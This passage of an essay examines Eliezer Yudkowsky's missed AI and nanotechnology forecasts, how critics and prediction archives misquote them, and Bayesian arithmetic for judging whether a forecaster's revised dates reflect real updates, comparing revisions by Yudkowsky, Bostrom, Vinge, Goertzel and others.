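Garfinkel otherwise stood by his view that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that people should discuss the records of influential thinkers in public. Bensinger agreed about public discussion but disliked how Garfinkel had gone about it. Bensinger thought people in effective altruism deferred far too much to everyone and should build more models of their own. He wrote that Yudkowsky should get a fairly large share of the deference, but that there should be less of it overall.

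### The old claims in 2025 and 2026

Some criticism of Yudkowsky in 2025 did not depend on his failed timeline predictions. Collier's argument against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was about the fast takeoff, which Yudkowsky still expects. Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's visions of the future. According to Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, it begins with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including perfect health and immortality. *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of the book, calls Becker "quite fair to the protagonists" and agrees with him that some of the world's richest men were spending enormous sums because of unhinged beliefs. This objection is to the content of the beliefs and the money behind them.

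*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical post from late November 2025 or later, presents Yudkowsky's forecasts of 1999 and 2000 as an urgent reason to build a friendly AI before tiny self-replicating machines devour the Earth. Its argument is that if 10⁵² people might live in the future, even a 1-in-10⁴⁰ chance of saving them is worth a trillion lives, which at $3,000 a life justifies spending $3 quadrillion. The author then claims a 1-in-10⁴⁸ chance of doing the job personally for $1 million a year over ten or twenty years. By the same calculation, that chance is worth 10,000 lives, or $30 million, which is more than the total cost of $10 million to $20 million.

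The satirist quotes both forecasts at length and keeps the words "only a guess", but the summary is less exact. It attributes to Yudkowsky a forecast of an over 70% chance that nanotechnology would cause human extinction. He had given a 30% chance of survival and did not divide the rest among possible causes. The summary also omits that he later disowned everything he wrote in those years.

In a serious comment under the post, the author explained why informal track records are unreliable. Friends and relatives who pick their own shares could easily compare their results with the market, but they seldom do, or do so only when their shares are up. People who misjudge a purely numerical record are unlikely to judge their own half-remembered predictions about AI fairly. This applies equally to Yudkowsky, his admirers, and critics who remember only his failures.

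Patrick Grady built a website that collects failed AI predictions, the same one that gives 2033 as Bostrom's predicted date. In a preface reproduced in The Living Library's *The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions*, Grady promises "neither ridicule nor vindication". His two entries for Yudkowsky are unreliable as quotations. One quotes him as writing in 1999 that there was a greater than 70% chance that people would develop nanotechnology between 2003 and 2015, and that it would kill everyone by default. Grady cites Garfinkel's essay, but the essay contains no such quotation. The entry appears to combine Garfinkel's own description with the numbers in the 1999 message. The closest actual forecast is in the *Plan*, which gave nanotechnology a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015.

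The other entry covers the Institute's forecast of 2008 or 2010. Grady gives the right years, but he changes the Institute's "our best guess" into a guess by Yudkowsky alone, drops the condition about funding, and lists the predicted arrival as 2010, although the range ran to 2020. He is more generous than Garfinkel about what came afterwards, noting in both entries that Yudkowsky has since acknowledged the error.

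A larger collection, Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, covers 44 claims by 30 people whose deadlines had passed by 28 August 2026. Elon Musk has six entries and Yudkowsky three. The list leaves out predictions that came true, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. In a companion list with one claim per person, 22 of the 23 forecasters had expected AI too soon. That result largely reflects how the compilers chose the claims, since someone who said in 2001 that AI would take until 2100 has no deadline to miss yet. Keenable warns that a miss counts against "the stated deadline and scope, not motives, expertise, or a career".

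## When a changed forecast is an update on evidence: the cases compared

A list of missed deadlines shows which forecasters were wrong, but not what they should have done as the deadlines approached. Forecasters sometimes move a date as an excuse, but one who reasons perfectly will also move it, by an amount that anyone can work out in advance.

### How far a date moves by itself

Suppose that at the start of 2005 someone expects AI to arrive by the start of 2020 and considers it equally likely to arrive at any time in those fifteen years. The midpoint of their forecast is 2012.5. If AI hasn't arrived by the start of 2010, they rule out the first five years and spread their belief evenly over the remaining ten, so the midpoint moves to 2015. If it still hasn't arrived by the start of 2015, the midpoint moves to 2017.5. Both revisions are correct, and the only thing the person has learned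 about AI is that it hasn't arrived yet.

A forecast date can even move back by more years than have passed. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy, arriving between 2005 and 2020, or hard, arriving between 2020 and 2100, and spreads the probability evenly within each period. In 2005 the midpoint is 2020. After five years without AI, the hard case looks more likely and the midpoint moves back 13 years, to 2033. Someone making excuses in 2010 might also say 2033, but this forecaster could have announced in 2005 that five years without AI would lead them to that date.

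*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out how hope should change during a search or a wait. In one of its problems, there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. In general, if the initial chance is *L* and *i* of *n* drawers have turned out empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk is *L*(*n* − *i*)/(*n* − *iL*), and the chance that it is in the next drawer is *L*/(*n* − *iL*).

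The years in a forecast range work like the drawers. In October 2001 Yudkowsky put nine-tenths of his probability between 2005 and 2020, with under 5% before 2005 and under 5% after 2020. His curve peaked at 2008 to 2010, but we can simplify it to a flat 6% a year, with exactly 5% on each side.

| Start of year, with no Singularity so far | Chance it comes before 2020 | Chance it comes in the next year |
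|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 95% | 6% |
| 2015 | 86% | 17% |
| 2019 | 55% | 55% |

Someone who held this forecast throughout would have entered 2019 thinking that the Singularity would probably come that year, even though they were less sure of the forecast than ever. Growing excitement near a deadline therefore isn't a sign of bad reasoning. A year later, they would have assigned all their probability to dates after 2020, which they had originally given only 5%.

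The passage of time doesn't explain Yudkowsky's next change of forecast. By the same calculation, it would have left only a 6% chance, at the start of 2007, of a date after 2020. Yet in a talk that year he expected the necessary technologies "sometime in the next few decades". He must have changed his mind for some other reason, most likely his discovery in late 2002 that he didn't know how to build a safe AI.

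### What a miss should cost

A comparison of two forecasters, again with invented figures, shows how much a missed date should count against one of them. One gave a 90% chance that AI would arrive by 2020, and the other gave 30%. They therefore gave non-arrival chances of 10% and 70%, so when 2020 passes without AI, the evidence favours the second by seven to one. A reader who had thought the two equally likely to have the right picture should now give the second a seven-eighths chance of having it. A reader who had thought the first four times as likely to have it should now favour the second by seven to four. If AI had arrived by 2020, the evidence would have favoured the first by three to one.

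Yudkowsky's real forecast did worse than the invented forecast of 90%. He gave dates after 2020 a probability of less than 5%, so the evidence favours the forecaster who said 30% over him by at least fourteen to one. He allowed for dates up to 2025 if there was no organised drive for the Singularity, but that only delays the same result by five years.

Yudkowsky had also given nanotechnology at most a 5% chance of arriving after 2020. The two misses together count for little more than one, because the forecasts were linked. Both relied on a belief in very fast technological progress, and one of his reasons for expecting AI sooner was that nanotechnology was moving quickly. Once one forecast had failed, the other was much more likely to fail too. If they had been independent, the chance of missing both would have been at most one in 400, and missing both would have badly discredited his forecasting.

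This arithmetic doesn't work for a target date, because a target has no probability attached. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't count on finishing by 2005 or on having until 2020. Scoring 2005 as though he had given it 90% would penalise him by ten to one against a sceptic who had ruled it out. He actually gave earlier dates a chance of under 5%, which makes the penalty at most about 1.05 to one.

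Armstrong and colleagues treat plans as a separate kind of prediction, a conditional claim that anyone who carries out the plan will reach the goal. Nobody carried out Yudkowsky's plan for an AI industry, and he dropped it within about a year. Goertzel's ten years to a Singularity "if we really, really try" is the same kind of conditional claim.

A plan still implies claims about the world. Armstrong and colleagues advise critics to look for the most reasonable testable version of a claim, without weakening a view they like or exaggerating one they dislike. A fair version of the *Plan* might be that a well-funded effort could produce a self-improving AI within about ten years. Companies have since spent far more than Yudkowsky had asked for, over longer periods, without setting off a takeoff. This counts against the claim but doesn't refute it, since none of the companies used his design.

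### Why beliefs shouldn't drift predictably

If you know that tomorrow's evidence will make you more confident on average, you should be more confident already. This is the idea behind conservation of expected evidence, the rule that today's belief should equal the average of the beliefs you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For a claim *H* and a possible observation *E*, it is written

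P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) P(not *E*).

LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives two older names for the rule, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

The forecaster whose midpoint moved from 2012.5 to 2015 did not break the rule. In 2005 the forecaster gave AI a one-third chance of arriving before 2010, with an average arrival date of 2007.5 in that case, and a two-thirds chance of arriving later, with an average of 2015. One-third of 2007.5 plus two-thirds of 2015 is 2012.5, the original midpoint. The change may look like a violation because people who are still arguing about AI timelines in 2010 see only the case in which the date moved later.

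The rule requires the expected change in a belief to be zero, but the direction of the change can still be predictable. *Martingale Score* (2025), which proposes a test of reasoning in language models, overstates the rule as a ban on updates whose direction is predictable from the earlier belief alone. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, called a similar reading a common misconception in a 2023 essay. If you are 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to open the newspaper, you should be 99% sure that your confidence will rise. The rule still holds, because the probable rise of one percentage point is balanced by a 1% chance of falling to zero.

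Carlsmith also explains that there should never be more than a one-in-*x* chance that your probability for something will rise to *x* times its present value. Suppose your probability is 10% and there is a 20% chance it will reach 60%. That possibility alone would contribute 12% to the average of your possible future probabilities, which should equal your present 10%.

Under this rule, anyone who calls a date absurd should also think it unlikely that they will later find it plausible. In 2001 Yudkowsky gave only about a 5% chance to dates after 2025, even without an organised drive, so he should have seen at most a one-in-ten chance of ever giving half his probability to dates after 2040. One reader later recalled, without being sure of the year, that Yudkowsky divided his planning about equally between Singularities before and after 2040. If that is right, he made a change he should have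 considered very unlikely. That might have been bad luck, but more probably the 5% was too low.

Repeated shifts in one direction are suspicious when they are larger than the passage of time can explain. A forecaster who says "ten years" every decade may be assuming the same chance each year, but if each delay comes as a surprise and the forecaster is just as confident in the next date, something is wrong with the method. Yudkowsky's dates moved earlier until 2001, later by 2007, and earlier again by 2024, so they don't fit this pattern. He was open about the first move. *What's in store for 2008?* (Fehlinger, 2001) quotes a message in which he lists the shift from 2025 to 2008 among positions he had changed.

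Swings like this need a different test. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) uses the fact that, for an ideal reasoner, the expected movement of a belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, movement is the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose Yudkowsky put the chance of a Singularity by 2010 at 5% in 1996, 50% in 2001 and 5% again in 2003. These numbers are invented but roughly follow his statements. The movement is 0.45² + 0.45², or about 0.4, while the net fall in uncertainty is zero.

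The test needs an average over many sequences, because even a good reasoner sometimes meets misleading evidence and then has to turn back. Still, so much movement for so little gain is what one would expect from someone who overreacts to weak evidence, and in 1997 Yudkowsky had moved his date by 17 years based on two figures, one of which he had misremembered.

### The standard Yudkowsky set

In August 2007, shortly before the peak years of his old forecast, Yudkowsky published two short essays on how to change one's mind. Many of his readers adopted the essays as rules, so it is fair to judge his later revisions by them.

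*Update Yourself Incrementally* argues that a sound theory can survive some contrary evidence. If a coin is expected to land heads 95% of the time, one tail in twenty flips is normal. But each piece of contrary evidence should still lower a person's confidence a little, and if more keeps coming, there is "no point in constructing excuses".

Yudkowsky's 2001 forecast shows how these small losses add up. The flat version of it can be compared with the forecast of a sceptic who gave the Singularity a 1% chance each year from 2005. The evidence favours the sceptic by only 1.06 to one after one uneventful year, about 2.5 to one after ten, and about sixteen to one by the start of 2020. Someone following the essay would have lost confidence in the forecast every year, but mostly in the last five. Nobody can tell whether Yudkowsky did this, because he gave no dates for most of those years.

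The other essay, *The Importance of Saying "Oops"*, argues that it is better to admit a big mistake all at once, a lesson Yudkowsky repeated in his 2008 posts. He describes how the executives of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, never admitted to a large mistake, only to a long series of small ones. The two essays are compatible, though they seem to give opposite advice, because the first deals with evidence that arrives gradually and the second with the failure of an assumption that supports many other beliefs.

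Yudkowsky also lists phrases people use to protect their pride when admitting an error, including "It could have worked". His 2021 defence of his teenage self, that enough effort might have produced an AI by 2005, closely resembles that phrase, though it may be true.

Others have met the standard more fully. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who had publicly dismissed the risk from AI. After changing his mind, Karnofsky wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive and what he had learned.

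Carlsmith found an error in his own numbers without needing an event to expose it. He had published a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then. Dividing the first by the second gives about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is built, which meant he expected to be 92% sure that things would be fine once it existed. He realised that he would be much more frightened than that, so the 5% was too low.

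### The revisions side by side

A changed forecast is more likely to be an update than an excuse if the author named the claim that had failed, gave a reason, and revised the beliefs that depended on that claim. It is also more likely to be an update if the author did this before the forecast date passed, when the new view could still have turned out wrong.

| Revision | Named the claim | Gave a reason | Changed related beliefs | Before or after the date |
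|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, January 2001: 2025 becomes 2008 | Yes | Yes, four | Yes: less hardware and a smaller team | Before |
| Yudkowsky, late 2002: not ready to build an AI (explained in 2008) | The design, but not the date | Yes | Yes, but without saying so: "decades" by 2007 | Before 2008 |
| Yudkowsky's homepage: disowns everything up to 2001 | No | No | Can't tell | After 2008, in its present wording |
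| Yudkowsky, September 2021: a large, competitive industry might produce the first dangerous AI | Partly; he still expected a small project | Not clearly | No: everyone would still die | No date set |
| Yudkowsky, December 2021: his teenage dates | 2020 and the nanowar, but not 2008 | Yes: nobody knew enough | Yes: he avoided naming years | After |
| Bostrom, 2008: under 50% by 2033 | Yes, as a clarification | Yes, about his wording | No | Before |
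| Vinge, 2009: no catastrophe first | Yes | No, though it is obvious | None needed | Before |
| Goertzel, 2024: 2027 to 2032 | No | Only the old condition about effort | Can't tell | After 2016 |

Yudkowsky's revision of January 2001 does best on these questions, yet it left him with a forecast that failed badly. He changed his mind publicly, gave his reasons, and adjusted his strategy to match, but the reasons were weak. When Samantha Atkins asked for evidence, Yudkowsky answered that his job was to make his best guess from the best argument he had. A forecaster can therefore respond to reasons in the right way and still make a forecast worse, so a reader has to judge the evidence as well as the procedure.

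The change of late 2002 had much better grounds, since Yudkowsky had found that he didn't know how to build the AI. He also changed course while he still had something to lose by it, about six years before 2008. If he had written in 2003 that the forecast had lost its main support, this would have been an exemplary revision. Instead, he explained the design error in 2008 and left readers to work out what it meant for the date.

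By December 2021 both dates he quoted had passed, so readers learned nothing new about the world from his admission that they were wrong. They could still learn from his explanation what he thought had gone wrong. He blamed trying to put any date on AI's arrival more than any particular assumption behind the 2008 date.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* is a more specific post-mortem of the 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that Yudkowsky had criticised. It finds that the report's assumptions had mostly held up where critics challenged them, although its date in the 2050s now looked about twenty years too late. It then tries to identify which step between the assumptions and the date had failed. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the report, had moved her date to 2040 by 2022. Two years without AI can only push a midpoint later, so she must have moved it earlier because of something she had learned or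 reconsidered.

Bostrom and Vinge revised their claims well before the dates they had forecast, but neither was responding to news about AI. Bostrom explained the strength of his claim, and Vinge added a condition that most readers would have assumed. Vinge repeated his window unchanged in 2010. If probability were spread evenly over that window, the years already past would have moved the midpoint from 2017.5 to about 2020.

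Kurzweil and Legg don't appear in the table because they kept their dates. Keeping a date is justified only if encouraging evidence of progress offsets the years that passed uneventfully. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), Kurzweil's 2045 date rests largely on a hardware trend and a guess at how much computation would disrupt society. As long as hardware keeps to the trend, his method gives him no reason to move the date, even if his guess about disruption is wrong.

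In 2011, Legg's average estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028, and in 2023 he still gave even odds that it would arrive by then. Twelve years without human-level AI should have pushed his estimate back, but those years also included AlphaGo and GPT-4. He could reasonably have decided that this progress offset the lost time.
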